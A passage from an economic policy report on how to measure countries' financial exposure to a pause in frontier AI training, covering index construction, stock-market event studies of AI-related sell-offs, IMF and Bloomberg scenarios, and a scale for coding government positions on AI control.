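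The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to this kind of work. It describes two main ways to handle missing data: dropping the incomplete cases or estimating the missing values. Most estimation methods assume that whether a value is missing is unrelated to what the value is. That assumption is doubtful for sovereign funds, because a state with a large and politically sensitive fund may be the least willing to publish its holdings. Giving Abu Dhabi the average of more open states could badly understate its exposure, so it is better to leave the gap.

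### Scaling and weighting

A composite index is a single score made by putting several indicators on a common scale and weighting them. The simplest common scale is a ranking. On Bank of America's export figures, Taiwan ranks first, South Korea second and China third, with equal steps between them. Rescaling keeps the distances:

Score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

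Taiwan then scores 100, South Korea 24 and China 0. Rescaling suits exposure better because the size of a loss matters more than a country's place in a list. The OECD handbook points out two weaknesses in rescaling. One extreme value can distort all the other scores. Without Taiwan, South Korea would jump from 24 to 100 although nothing in Korea had changed. Rescaling also stretches narrow ranges, so a country whose sovereign fund held AI assets worth 1 per cent of GDP would still score 100 if that was the highest figure in the group. A fixed reference point, such as 100 for exports worth a quarter of GDP, avoids both problems.

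Choosing weights for the indicators is harder. The example below covers four economies and fills gaps in the data with several assumptions. AI investment adds 0.7 percentage points to growth in the United States, an assumed 0.1 in Taiwan and South Korea, and nothing in Norway. Exports are measured in value-added terms and assumed to be 1 per cent of GDP for the United States and zero for Norway. Norway's stock market has no AI companies, but of the four economies, only Norway has a sovereign fund with AI assets.

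| | Investment | Exports | Stocks | Fund | Equal weights | Output weights | Savings weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 14 | 100 | 85 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 38 |
| United States | 100 | 5 | 74 | 0 | 45 | 37 | 26 |
| South Korea | 14 | 55 | 100 | 0 | 42 | 50 | 32 |
| Norway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 10 | 50 |

The output weights are 50 per cent for exports, 20 each for investment and stocks, and 10 for the fund. They would suit a labour ministry worried about factories and jobs. A finance ministry might prefer the savings weights, which are 50 per cent for the fund, 20 each for exports and stocks, and 10 for investment. Switching from the output weights to the savings weights moves Norway from last place to first.

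Equal weights are no more neutral than other weights. The OECD handbook calls all weights value judgements and warns that equal ones can hide the lack of a reason for choosing them. Statistical methods can derive weights from how the indicators vary together, but they are unreliable when the comparison covers only a few countries.

The scores above are weighted sums, so a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, favors countries that score high on every indicator. Each of the four economies has at least one zero, so all four would score zero. That would make sense for an index of the ability to build frontier models, since a country with plenty of chips but no electricity can't train anything. It doesn't make sense for exposure, because Norway's fund would lose just as much money in a crash whether or not Norway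 made chips.

### Double counting

A single chip sale can appear in several indicators. Suppose a Korean company exports $100 of memory chips a year. It spends $20 on imported materials and $30 on wages, and keeps $50 as profit. Investors value the company at ten times its profit, and Norway's fund owns 2 per cent of it.

| Where the sale appears | Amount |
|---|---|
| South Korea's exports | $100 a year |
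| South Korea's GDP | $80 a year |
| The company's profit | $50 a year |
| The company's market value | $500 |
| Norway's fund | $10 |

If the sale disappeared for good, the loss would be $80 a year, although adding these up gives $740. Ignoring taxes, Korean workers would lose $30 of the $80. If Koreans own half the shares, Korean shareholders would lose $25, Norway's fund $1 and other foreign shareholders $24. The $500 fall in market value is the same loss as the $50 drop in annual profit, measured as wealth instead of income.

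South Korea's export exposure overstates what Koreans would lose, because it includes profits that belong to foreigners. Counting some of those profits again under Norway matters little while the two countries have separate entries, but it would inflate a world total.

Statisticians often check for double counting by testing whether two indicators are correlated, but a high correlation does not prove that they overlap. The OECD handbook gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 but arguably measure different things. Taiwan's chip exports and TSMC's weight in the stock market also tend to rise together, and tracing the money, as in the example above, is a better way to find out how much they overlap.

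### Converting everything to one unit

An analyst can avoid choosing weights by converting each indicator into a yearly loss as a percentage of GDP. The table below shows these losses for a halt to training runs that also cuts AI share prices by 40 per cent.

| | Lost production | Lower spending after the fall in share prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2.2% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| South Korea | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
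| United States | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Norway | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Lost production is calculated with the loss formula, using the same inputs as for the invented chip exporter, so a tenth of AI-dependent output disappears in the first year. American AI investment, after subtracting imports, is assumed to be 2 per cent of GDP. In Taiwan and South Korea, spending falls by four cents for each dollar of wealth residents lose. Norway's government withdraws 2.7 per cent of its smaller fund each year.

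The American spending figure is based on The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, which estimates that a share crash like the dotcom one would cut US consumer spending by 1.6 per cent of GDP. If the dotcom crash lowered the S&P 500 by about 40 per cent, and AI companies' losses alone would lower it by 14 per cent, the fall in spending would be about a third as large.

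These assumptions also affect the ranking, but evidence can in principle correct them, unlike the choice to give exports a weight of 50 per cent. The conversion also corrects the savings weights, which put Norway first based on the size of its fund rather than the yearly income from it.

The main drawback is false precision. If Taiwanese factories could redirect only a fifth of the affected activity instead of three-fifths, Taiwan's total would rise from 3.3 to 5.5 per cent while Norway's stayed the same. Ranges are therefore safer than single figures. The analyst also multiplies each total by the probability of a pause to get an expected loss, which does not change the countries' ranking if the pause would apply worldwide.

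### Profile or single score

The United States and South Korea have similar scores with equal weights (45 and 42), but a pause would affect them very differently. Korea would need new customers for its memory chips. The United States would lose a great deal of investment, but imports would fall with it, and much of the damage would come from shareholders spending less.

The IMF similarly distinguishes producers from buyers. Taiwan and South Korea supply 62 per cent of net trade in AI computing hardware, while the United States and China take more than 75 per cent of net imports, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). Norway belongs in neither group because it is exposed through ownership. Averaging production, investment and ownership into one figure hides which type of exposure a government has to worry about.

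Established indices can also give similar overall scores to countries with different strengths. In a UN index of technology achievement that the OECD handbook uses as its main example, Finland scored 74 overall and Japan 70. Finland scored 19 for patents and 100 for science students, while Japan scored 100 for patents and 36 for science students.

There is still a case for a single score. Mazziotta (2024), of Italy's national statistics institute, argues that the human eye cannot take in more than three dimensions. A table of ten countries and four indicators has forty entries. A single score also attracts more press coverage than separate indicators. Readers who get only the separate indicators will probably combine them anyway, using weights they never state.

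It is better to publish each country's profile of four indicators without a composite score. The indicators already fit on one line per country, so a score would simplify the comparison only slightly. A score also requires complete data, which hardly any of the ten economies have. And if governments ever negotiated compensation for a pause, each would have a reason to argue for the weights that made its own losses look largest. Where the data allow, a range for the yearly loss under a named type of pause can serve as the headline figure.

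### Published rankings

Several forecasters have compared how badly a downturn in AI would hurt different economies. In June 2026, Bloomberg Economics modelled the effects of a burst AI bubble, and 凤凰网's *AI泡沫若破裂代价多大？* (2026) describes the method. Bloomberg Economics entered four assumptions into a model of the world economy: the S&P 500 falls by 20 per cent, uncertainty rises, companies pay more to borrow and data-centre construction pauses.

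In the first year, Taiwan loses about 4 per cent of GDP and South Korea more than 2 per cent. US growth in 2027 falls by 1.5 percentage points. The effect on Europe is smaller, and the world loses 1.3 per cent of GDP, or $1.6 trillion. Bloomberg describes these results as rough estimates for one scenario.

S&P Global (2025) ranked countries differently in December, with the United States suffering the most damage. Its scenario has a much larger financial shock, in which the S&P 500 loses more than half its value, technology companies default on their debts and more than 2.5 million American jobs are lost. The larger the fall in share prices, the more the damage shifts towards countries whose households own many shares.

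The ranking also depends on the unit. If US GDP is about $30 trillion, Bloomberg's scenario costs the United States roughly $450 billion, the largest loss in dollars. Taiwan loses only about $40 billion, but that is the largest loss as a share of GDP, which is usually the more relevant measure for judging how strongly a government might resist a pause.

Two other forecasters also expect Taiwan and South Korea to suffer at least as much as the United States, according to World Journal's *AI支出泡沫一旦破滅 台韓恐受重傷*. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics points out that most AI spending goes on equipment and parts from those two economies, and that their investors have invested heavily in technology shares. Dario Perkins of TS Lombard expects only a mild contraction in the United States, because imports would fall along with investment.

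Some comparisons use a single indicator. Mint's *AI bubble?* (2026) reports that the fund manager 360 ONE Asset considers India relatively safe because its ten largest companies make up only 19 per cent of its stock market. The firm compares this with 33 per cent for the ten largest companies in the United States, 47 per cent for the two largest in South Korea and 39 per cent for the single largest in Taiwan. These figures are hard to compare because the number of companies counted varies between countries, and India's ten largest may have nothing to do with AI.

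Countries with little AI industry can also lose a lot. An economist writing in The Jakarta Post (2026) estimates that a 5 per cent drop in US technology investment would cost the United States, Britain and the euro area up to one percentage point of GDP each, and that the euro area would take longest to recover. Japan's stock market moves closely with American technology shares, according to AMRO research in The Business Times' *Asia on front line of economic risk*. Germany and Japan could therefore lose more than any of the four indicators would show, even if the table were complete.

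### Indices of readiness and job exposure

Many published indices of "AI exposure" measure how much AI could change a country's work. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines exposure scores for each occupation with employment data for 141 countries, and finds that exposure is about 50 per cent higher in Europe and Central Asia than in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank estimates that AI threatens 14.2 per cent of jobs in rich economies and 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income ones (reported in TechCentral.ie, *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows*, 2026).

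Readiness indices measure how well a country could use AI. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries, and according to CoinGeek, its top five are Singapore, Denmark, the United States, the Netherlands and Estonia. The consultancy BCG similarly defines readiness as an economy's ability to implement and integrate AI.

Neither kind of index shows how much income a country earns from the building of larger models. Denmark, for example, could use AI extremely well without selling any chips. A country with a high score for job exposure could even gain from a pause, if its workers expect to lose their jobs to better models. Job exposure therefore belongs in the calculation of net stake.

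### From exposure to net stake

Turning economic exposure into net stake takes three main adjustments, and the data for them range from partial to almost non-existent.

**Protected industries.** A pause would give some workers and exporters more time before better models competed with them. Occupational data and service-export statistics can show which countries have the most to protect. A study reported by CTech, an Israeli business news site, finds that Israel and Britain both have highly exposed workforces and depend heavily on exporting the affected services. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* argues that AI also threatens the entry-level industries through which poorer countries develop.

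Converting these data into money is harder, because a job that AI could change will not necessarily be lost, and a pause would not necessarily save it. Nobody has measured how much of an exposed industry's output a pause would save, but if the industry made up 5 per cent of GDP and a pause saved a tenth of it for one year, the gain would be 0.5 per cent of GDP.

**Access to later technology.** Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, provide usable estimates of the output at stake if better models arrive late, though only for the United States. Their model, published by Anthropic's research institute, treats jobs as bundles of tasks and calculates how output changes as AI takes over more of them. By 2030, AI raises US GDP by 1.6 per cent in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in the substantial one and 32.4 per cent in the extreme one, according to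 Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*

Those figures compare AI with no AI at all, so they include gains from models that already exist. Assuming that a pause delays every gain by one year gives a rough upper limit on the loss. US output in 2030 would be less than half a per cent lower in the modest scenario and roughly 11 per cent lower in the extreme scenario, where the economy grows by 15 per cent a year instead of about 2. The terms of a pause could partly offset the loss for countries with no leading developer, for example by promising them access to models built afterwards. The value of that promise would depend on the pause treaty, which nobody has written yet.

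**Avoided accidents.** No country has usable data on the accidents a pause might prevent, because those that matter most have not happened. The analyst has to multiply an assumed amount of damage by an assumed fall in its probability. If a pause lowered the chance of a $500 billion cyberattack by ten percentage points, the expected gain would be $50 billion, or about 0.04 per cent of world GDP. If the damage were instead a full year of world output, the same ten points would be worth 10 per cent of GDP, three times Taiwan's loss in the conversion above.

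The economies that would lose most from a pause also have the most to gain from preventing an accident that ended the boom. The IMF warns that an AI system running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack using AI, could destroy investors' confidence in the technology, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). If a pause lowered the chance of such a crash by ten percentage points, and the crash would cost Taiwan the 4 per cent of GDP in Bloomberg's scenario, the pause would save Taiwan an expected 0.4 per cent of GDP. Europe would save less because it has less to lose from a crash.

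## Checking the indicators against market falls and economic forecasts

No country has yet halted frontier training, so analysts cannot compare the indicators with actual losses. They can still check the indicators indirectly, against how share prices moved when a slowdown began to look more likely and against economists' models of what would happen if the AI boom ended.

### How an event study works

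An event study estimates the effect of a piece of news from price movements beyond what would otherwise be expected. The analyst first chooses an event window, the day or days on which the news could have moved prices. The next step is to estimate the expected return, meaning the price change that would have happened without the news. The usual method takes several months of earlier prices and works out how closely a share or index follows a wider market:

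Expected return = a + b × market return

Abnormal return = actual return − expected return

- a is the average daily change when the wider market is flat.
- b is the number of per cent the share or index usually moves when the wider market moves by 1 per cent.

Suppose a is zero and Korean shares usually move 1.2 times as much as world shares. If world shares fall by 0.5 per cent on a day when Korean shares fall by 3.26 per cent, the expected return is −0.6 per cent and the abnormal return is about −2.7 per cent. For a longer window, the analyst adds up the daily abnormal returns.

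The result means little without a comparison with ordinary daily movements. In late September 2026, option prices implied annual volatility of 44 per cent for large Korean shares, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI loses early gains as US tech rally fails to lift market* (2026). Dividing by the square root of 252 trading days gives a typical daily move (one standard deviation) of 2.8 per cent. At that volatility, a fall of 3.26 per cent or more would happen on roughly one day in eight without any special news.

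AI companies make up so much of the world's stock markets that news about AI moves the wider market too. Subtracting the return of a market benchmark therefore removes part of the news's effect. A benchmark that excludes AI companies avoids this problem.

A harder problem is that the method attributes the whole abnormal return to one event. If an oil shock and a call to slow AI each took 1.5 per cent off Korean shares on the same day, the method would attribute the full 3 per cent to the AI news. The best remedy is to average over many events, since oil shocks will not coincide with every proposal to slow AI.

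### The sell-off of 14 September

Amodei's essay calling for slower development appeared on a Saturday, so markets first reacted on Monday 14 September.

| Market | Index | Change | AI-related shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Kospi | −3.26% | SK Hynix −6.35%, Samsung −4.05% |
| Japan | Nikkei 225 | −0.81% | SoftBank −10.72%, Kioxia −6.37% |
| Taiwan | TAIEX | −0.70% | TSMC −1.24% |
| United States | S&P 500 | −0.48% | Philadelphia chip index −5.9% |
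| China | Shanghai Composite | −0.07% | ChiNext growth-company index −1.10% |
| Netherlands | AEX | Slightly down | ASML −6.1%, BE Semiconductor −7%, ASM International almost −9% |

The Korean figures come from The Korea Times' *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (2026), the Japanese figures from 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】全球AI核心決策層認同AI需放緩，日韓科技股齊暴跌* (2026), and the Taiwanese figures from 聯合新聞網's *台積電下挫30元拉低台股322點跌破月線 富邦金領軍金融股逆勢抗跌*. The American figures come from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026), the Chinese figures from Xinhua's *Chinese shares close lower Monday* (2026), and the Dutch figures from Nieuws.nl's *Chipbedrijven noteren flink lager, AEX sluit met klein verlies* (2026).

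Only three of these markets have a usable figure for concentration. AI companies made up about half of the Korean market, over 40 per cent of Taiwan's and over 35 per cent of the American market. Korea's index also fell the most, followed by Taiwan's and then the American index. This is weak support for the indicator, because the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

The sizes of the losses fit much less well. The Kospi fell almost five times as much as the TAIEX, although AI companies' weight in Korea was only slightly higher. An index's change is the weighted average of its companies' changes:

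Index change = w × change in AI shares + (1 − w) × change in other shares

Samsung and SK Hynix lost an average of 5.1 per cent, which took about 2.6 percentage points off the Kospi. TSMC's much smaller fall took about 0.5 points off the TAIEX. If TSMC had also lost 5.1 per cent, it would have taken 2.1 points off the index. A company's weight determines how much a given fall moves the index, but on this day the size of the fall mattered far more, and that can't be inferred from concentration.

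In Japan, the size and direction of the market move depended on the index used. The Nikkei fell, but the broader Topix rose by 0.7 per cent, according to Dow Jones' *MÄRKTE ASIEN/Uneinheitlich*. The Nikkei weights companies by share price, and it fell mainly because SoftBank plunged. SoftBank also faced a company-specific problem, because OpenAI, of which it owns about 13 per cent according to ANI (2026), had just postponed its stock-market listing to 2027.

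In the Netherlands, all three chip-equipment makers fell sharply while the AEX hardly moved. If ASML made up 15 per cent of the index, its fall alone lowered the AEX by 0.9 percentage points, so gains in other Dutch shares must have roughly offset it. An analyst who looked only at national indices would have concluded that the essay did not affect the Netherlands.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the S&P 500's technology sector fell by 1.67 per cent while communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, rose by 2.79 per cent. One possible reason is that Alphabet and Meta pay for the AI boom. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told Xinhua that slower growth in AI spending might hurt profits but would leave companies with more cash.

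The stock-market indicator should therefore separate companies that sell AI hardware from those that buy it. Adding Alphabet's weight to Nvidia's assumes that a slowdown would hurt both, and the first large test suggests otherwise. The twelve AI holdings of Norway's fund should be separated in the same way, since they include both sellers and buyers. A permanent halt could still hurt Alphabet badly if investors had been counting on profits from future models.

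### Oil, interest rates and inflation

Monday also brought news that a drone attack had closed a Saudi pipeline and that talks on reopening the Strait of Hormuz had been postponed. Brent crude rose above $108 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5 per cent for the first time since 2023. Monday was also Asian investors' first chance to react to American inflation figures, which had come out on Friday after Asian markets closed. Traders saw a 90 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*.

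Oil prices are a poor explanation for the Korean fall. Japan and Taiwan also import nearly all their oil, yet the Topix rose and the TAIEX fell only slightly. Oil prices probably moved the broad American market, which recovered during the day as they eased.

Interest rates are harder to rule out. Higher rates tend to help banks and hurt shares whose value depends on distant profits, and Korean bank shares rose by 1.5 to 5 per cent while chipmakers fell. Taiwanese shares split in a similar way on 15 October, when there was no AI slowdown in the news. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex suffers 6th steepest daily point loss led by tech stocks* reports that the index fell 3.41 per cent that day on fears of a US rate rise, while financial shares gained 0.73 per cent.

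Trading in New York provides better evidence. The ten-year yield ended the day at 4.96 per cent, slightly below where it started, but the chip index still closed down 5.9 per cent. An index of software shares rose by 3.3 per cent, although software companies are also sensitive to interest rates. Software shares had been falling because investors feared competition from AI companies, and slower AI development would reduce that competition.

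Cybersecurity companies gained even more, with CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rising by 12 to 14 per cent, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Amodei's warning about attacks by AI agents would explain those gains, whereas oil and bond yields would not. The essay thus contained two pieces of news for investors, that AI might develop more slowly and that it might be more dangerous than they had thought. President Trump's rejection of the essay, reported on the same day, made a government-imposed slowdown look less likely.

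A rough calculation can separate the chip-specific part of the Kospi's fall from the rest. If the two chipmakers made up half the index, other Korean shares lost about 1.4 per cent on average. With those shares as the benchmark and b equal to 1, the chipmakers' abnormal return was −3.7 per cent, which accounts for about 1.8 percentage points of the index's 3.26-point fall. The essay's effect could be larger than this, because the benchmark includes companies that supply or own the chipmakers. It could also be smaller, because rising yields hurt chip shares more than most.

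### Unchanged plans and falling prices

Many analysts expected the AI companies to keep spending. Seoul Shinmun reported that Billy Leung of the fund manager Global X said agreement among three chief executives did not change investment in memory or power. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a substantial new risk for chip shares but did not expect a large slowdown, since the leading developers had only recently announced big infrastructure projects.

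The fall in share prices is consistent with the indicators. In the earlier example, a company is worth $100 billion if scaling continues and $40 billion if it stops. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of a halt from zero to 8.5 per cent, the company's value falls by 5.1 per cent, the same as the Korean chipmakers' average. If a halt would destroy only 30 per cent of the value, the estimate would have to rise to 17 per cent to produce the same fall. Because both cases fit the same price change, one day's fall cannot show how much a halt would cost.

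A market fall can still help compare companies' exposure. If investors in Seoul and Taipei saw the same rise in the chance of a halt in AI scaling, the ratio between two companies' abnormal returns would equal the ratio between their expected losses. SK Hynix fell five times as much as TSMC, which would suggest it is far more exposed, although its shares also swing more in response to almost any news.

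The length of the event window also changes the result. A one-day window would miss half of Taiwan's loss, because the index fell another 0.77 per cent on Tuesday. Dealers quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close lower as tech stocks fall on AI concerns* (2026) blamed the executives' warnings.

Korean shares had no net loss over a window of seven trading days. By 22 September the Kospi was 1.6 per cent above its level before the essay, and both chipmakers' shares were also above theirs. But this longer window includes the Federal Reserve's meeting and a fall in oil prices, so the recovery does not prove that the essay had no effect.

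In the same week, on 21 September, Finland and Norway launched the first call by governments for control. American technology shares reached a record that day, according to Nieuws.nl's *AEX-index verder omhoog na AI-rally op Wall Street* (2026). The Kospi rose 0.15 per cent the next day. Either investors expected little from the call or good news elsewhere outweighed it.

### The larger fall of 28 July

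The Kospi had fallen by 10.84 per cent on 28 July, more than three times as much as on 14 September, without any news of a pause. Roytburg (2026), in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*, lists three explanations that investors gave:

- The Chinese memory maker CXMT had risen by 466 per cent on its first day of trading in Shanghai.
- A Chinese state-backed company had reportedly begun mass production of an older type of lithography machine.
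- Cloud companies seemed to be spending more on AI than they could earn back. Alphabet's shares had fallen after it raised its spending plans.

Oil can't have been the cause, because its price fell that day.

SK Hynix fell 14.65 per cent and Samsung 13.39 per cent, according to Herald Business' *Kospi tumbles 10% in 'Black Tuesday' rout as foreigners dump shares*. In Taiwan, the Taiex fell 4.65 per cent and TSMC 2.98 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex suffers third steepest point drop amid AI spending concerns*. SK Hynix's fall was 4.9 times TSMC's, almost exactly the same ratio as on 14 September.

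The selling was broader on the July day than on the September day. In July every Korean sector fell, including financial companies, which lost 8.11 per cent. Only 36 of 917 shares rose, according to The Business Times' *South Korea's Kospi posts biggest fall since early March as chipmakers slump*. If the chipmakers made up half the index, the rest of the market lost about 7.7 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent in September. The Kospi fell another 5.98 per cent the day after the July fall.

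Some of the July fall was panic rather than a judgement about demand for chips. Contract prices for working memory were still rising by 20 to 30 per cent, and Korea's financial regulator was considering limits on funds that use borrowed money to bet on single shares. Those funds can make a fall worse because they have to sell as prices drop. The July fall therefore partly reflects how much Koreans had borrowed, which makes it an unreliable measure of national exposure.

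### Telling a pause from another AI downturn

Share prices have not yet shown that investors treat a pause differently from any other threat to AI spending. In both July and September, chipmakers' shares fell most, and the Korean market fell further than Taiwan's. Because share prices reacted in the same way to Chinese competition and to a call for slower development, they help identify which companies depend on AI hardware but are a poor guide to what a pause in particular would cost.

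The companies that gain may be a better clue. A slowdown in AI development should help software companies that fear being replaced, while a collapse in AI profits might scare investors away from the whole technology sector. September's rise in software shares fits this idea, but several had fallen in the preceding days and may just have been rebounding.

The Korea Times' *KOSPI tumbles back below 7,000 in 'Black Thursday' rout* (2026) reports that the Kospi fell 6.37 per cent on 16 July after Morgan Stanley pointed to delays to data-centre projects, including a one-year moratorium on new construction in New York. The moratorium is only local, but it resembles a construction halt more closely than anything Amodei proposed. The fall may also have had other causes, since CXMT had begun taking orders for its shares, American chip shares had fallen overnight and some investors were taking profits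 after sharp gains the day before.

A stronger study would use all the days on which a slowdown became more or less likely, such as the days of Amodei's two essays and the Call for Control. The analyst would calculate abnormal returns separately for hardware suppliers, cloud companies and software companies, then compare the averages with those on days of bad AI news unrelated to a pause.

Memory spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, offer another check. Matt Bryson of the investment firm Wedbush told Roytburg that these prices would move at once if the big cloud companies cut their orders. If chip shares fell after an announcement but spot prices stayed the same, investors would be worried about future orders, but customers would not yet have changed their plans.

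### Modelled AI corrections

In October 2026 the IMF modelled a scenario in which disappointing productivity or profits cause a sharp fall in AI investment and a steep decline in share prices. By 2028 world GDP is 1.1 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been and US GDP is 1.8 per cent lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). The IMF's deputy research director, Petya Koeva Brooks, said even this was unlikely to amount to a global recession.

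These figures imply that the world outside the United States loses roughly 0.9 to 1 per cent, depending on whether the calculation adjusts for differences in price levels. Small economies can lose much more than this average. In Bloomberg Economics' June scenario, the world loses 1.3 per cent of GDP, close to the IMF's figure, but Taiwan loses about 4 per cent.

The IMF expects a correction to spread through household wealth and through trade. Trade in AI goods grew by 29 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while total trade grew by 8.3 per cent, or 4.6 per cent without AI goods. These growth rates are consistent only if AI goods make up about 15 per cent of world trade. That share matches the one for the World Trade Organization's broad list of products and is far above the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent for servers and computer parts. The IMF's "AI goods" must therefore include many chips that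 end up in phones and cars.

A modelled loss also depends on the forecast it is measured against. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF's main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. Zee News' *IMF की बड़ी चेतावनी* (2026) reports that the IMF expects Taiwan's growth to slow from 10.7 per cent in 2026 to 4.3 per cent in 2027 even without a correction. The loss would be larger than 1.1 per cent if it were measured against a forecast in which AI spending kept growing at its recent pace.

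The models and the markets disagree about whether Taiwan or South Korea is more exposed.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Taiwan ÷ South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' weight in the stock market, December | Over 40% | About 47% | About 0.9 |
| Index fall on 14 September | 0.70% | 3.26% | 0.2 |
| Index fall on 28 July | 4.65% | 10.84% | 0.4 |
| Export exposure, share of GDP | 22% | 12% | 1.8 |
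| GDP loss in Bloomberg's scenario | About 4% | More than 2% | Under 2 |

South Korea looks more exposed than Taiwan on every stock-market measure, but Taiwan looks more exposed on both measures of production. The production measures are more reliable for estimating lost output, because Korean share prices also reflect volatile memory prices and borrowed money, and state-backed buying has supported TSMC's shares. Exports and Bloomberg's model agree, but they are not fully independent evidence, since a model of the world economy uses much the same trade data.

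Bloomberg's results also provide a check on the loss formula. Dividing them by export exposure gives a loss of about 18 per cent of AI export income in Taiwan and at least 17 per cent in South Korea. The earlier assumptions imply 10 per cent for a training halt and 50 per cent for a construction halt.

Since Bloomberg assumes that data-centre construction pauses, its result should be closer to 50 per cent. Either Bloomberg assumes a short or partial pause, or the formula's inputs for a construction halt are too pessimistic. The comparison is rough, because Bloomberg's loss estimates include the effects of lower share prices and higher borrowing costs. They also leave out much of what South Korea would lose from lower memory prices, which reduce its income more than its real GDP.

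None of these forecasts can test the sovereign fund indicator. GDP does not fall when a state fund's foreign shares lose value, so Norway could lose a large part of its savings while appearing almost unharmed in an economic model.

### A price correction and a legal halt

In a correction, chip prices fall until the chips sell. Universities and small cloud companies that could not afford them during the boom may then order some, which limits the loss of output. Under a cap on total computing power, buyers could add new chips only by retiring old ones, however low prices fell. The cap would therefore reduce chipmakers' sales more than a correction that began with the same fall in orders.

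A halt to training runs could be milder than either the IMF's correction or the stress test of Norway's fund, because companies would keep earning money from existing models.

Debt could cause trouble in both a market correction and a halt. Jason Wu of the IMF warned that if companies struggle to make money from AI, debts may become hard to pay and promised revenue may never arrive. Anthropic needs rapid growth to meet its computing commitments, and a halt could prevent that growth even if its current business stayed healthy. Governments could reduce that risk by announcing a halt well in advance or changing the terms of contracts, whereas a market correction usually comes without warning.

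A correction would also affect every country that sells AI hardware or owns AI shares, while a halt would bind only the countries that adopted it. If American developers stopped training and Chinese ones continued, suppliers would keep any Chinese orders that export controls allowed. The IMF's scenario doesn't account for these orders, so it could overstate suppliers' losses from an American halt.

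## Recording government positions on a pause

An analyst also needs to know which governments might support a pause. Leaders have said a great deal about frontier AI since September 2026, but few have mentioned a pause. To compare their statements with the exposure figures, the analyst needs a scale and rules for applying it.

### A five-level scale

| Level | Coding rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
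| 1. Rejects international control | The government says outright that it opposes international control of AI | United States: President Trump told the UN that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" |
| 2. Favours national freedom or access | Its main demand is to develop AI in its own way or to share in the benefits, and it asks for no common safety rules | India: its foreign minister defended each nation's right to shape its own AI |
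| 3. Supports testing and standards | It asks for common tests, standards or incident reports, or for an institution to oversee them | Singapore: its prime minister proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents |
| 4. Supports slowing | It says outright that frontier development should go more slowly | No government. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" |
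| 5. Supports a binding halt | It asks for an enforceable ban on some kind of frontier training or research | No government. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to halt work on AI that improves itself |

The examples for levels 4 and 5 come from outside government because no state in this comparison is clearly at either level. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) sets out the campaign group's demands, which also include licences for AI companies and criminal liability for their executives.

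The analyst codes the level a government states outright and records any level its words only suggest in a separate column. If a government's statements fall at several levels, the analyst codes the highest one it has endorsed. However, a government whose leader rejects international control stays at level 1, even if it accepts smaller forms of cooperation.

The scale orders governments by what they want to restrict, regardless of how binding the rules would be. A treaty that made testing compulsory would count as level 3, because companies could keep training larger models, while a voluntary slowdown would count as level 4. Analysts interested in legal force can add a yes-or-no column for whether each government wants a treaty.

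The codes are only ranks. Moving from level 3 to level 4 may be a much bigger step for a government than moving from level 2 to level 3, so an average of several countries' codes means little.

### The Call for Control

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, in which the signatories make three demands:

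1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they deploy a model and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

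None of these demands is a pause, because the signatories do not ask for any limit on training. Companies test a model before deployment, when most or all of its training is over, so a developer could meet the first demand in full and still train a larger model every few months. The developer would earn nothing from a model that kept failing its tests, which might discourage the next training run.

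The third demand comes closest to a pause. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. A body with similar powers could check whether countries were observing a limit on training. So far the signatories have agreed only to explore the idea, and they have not said what states should do once a threshold is crossed. The Call is not binding and creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

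Some campaigners thought it was far too cautious. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

The first 22 signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries:

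- Nordic and Baltic countries: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia
- the rest of Europe: Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova
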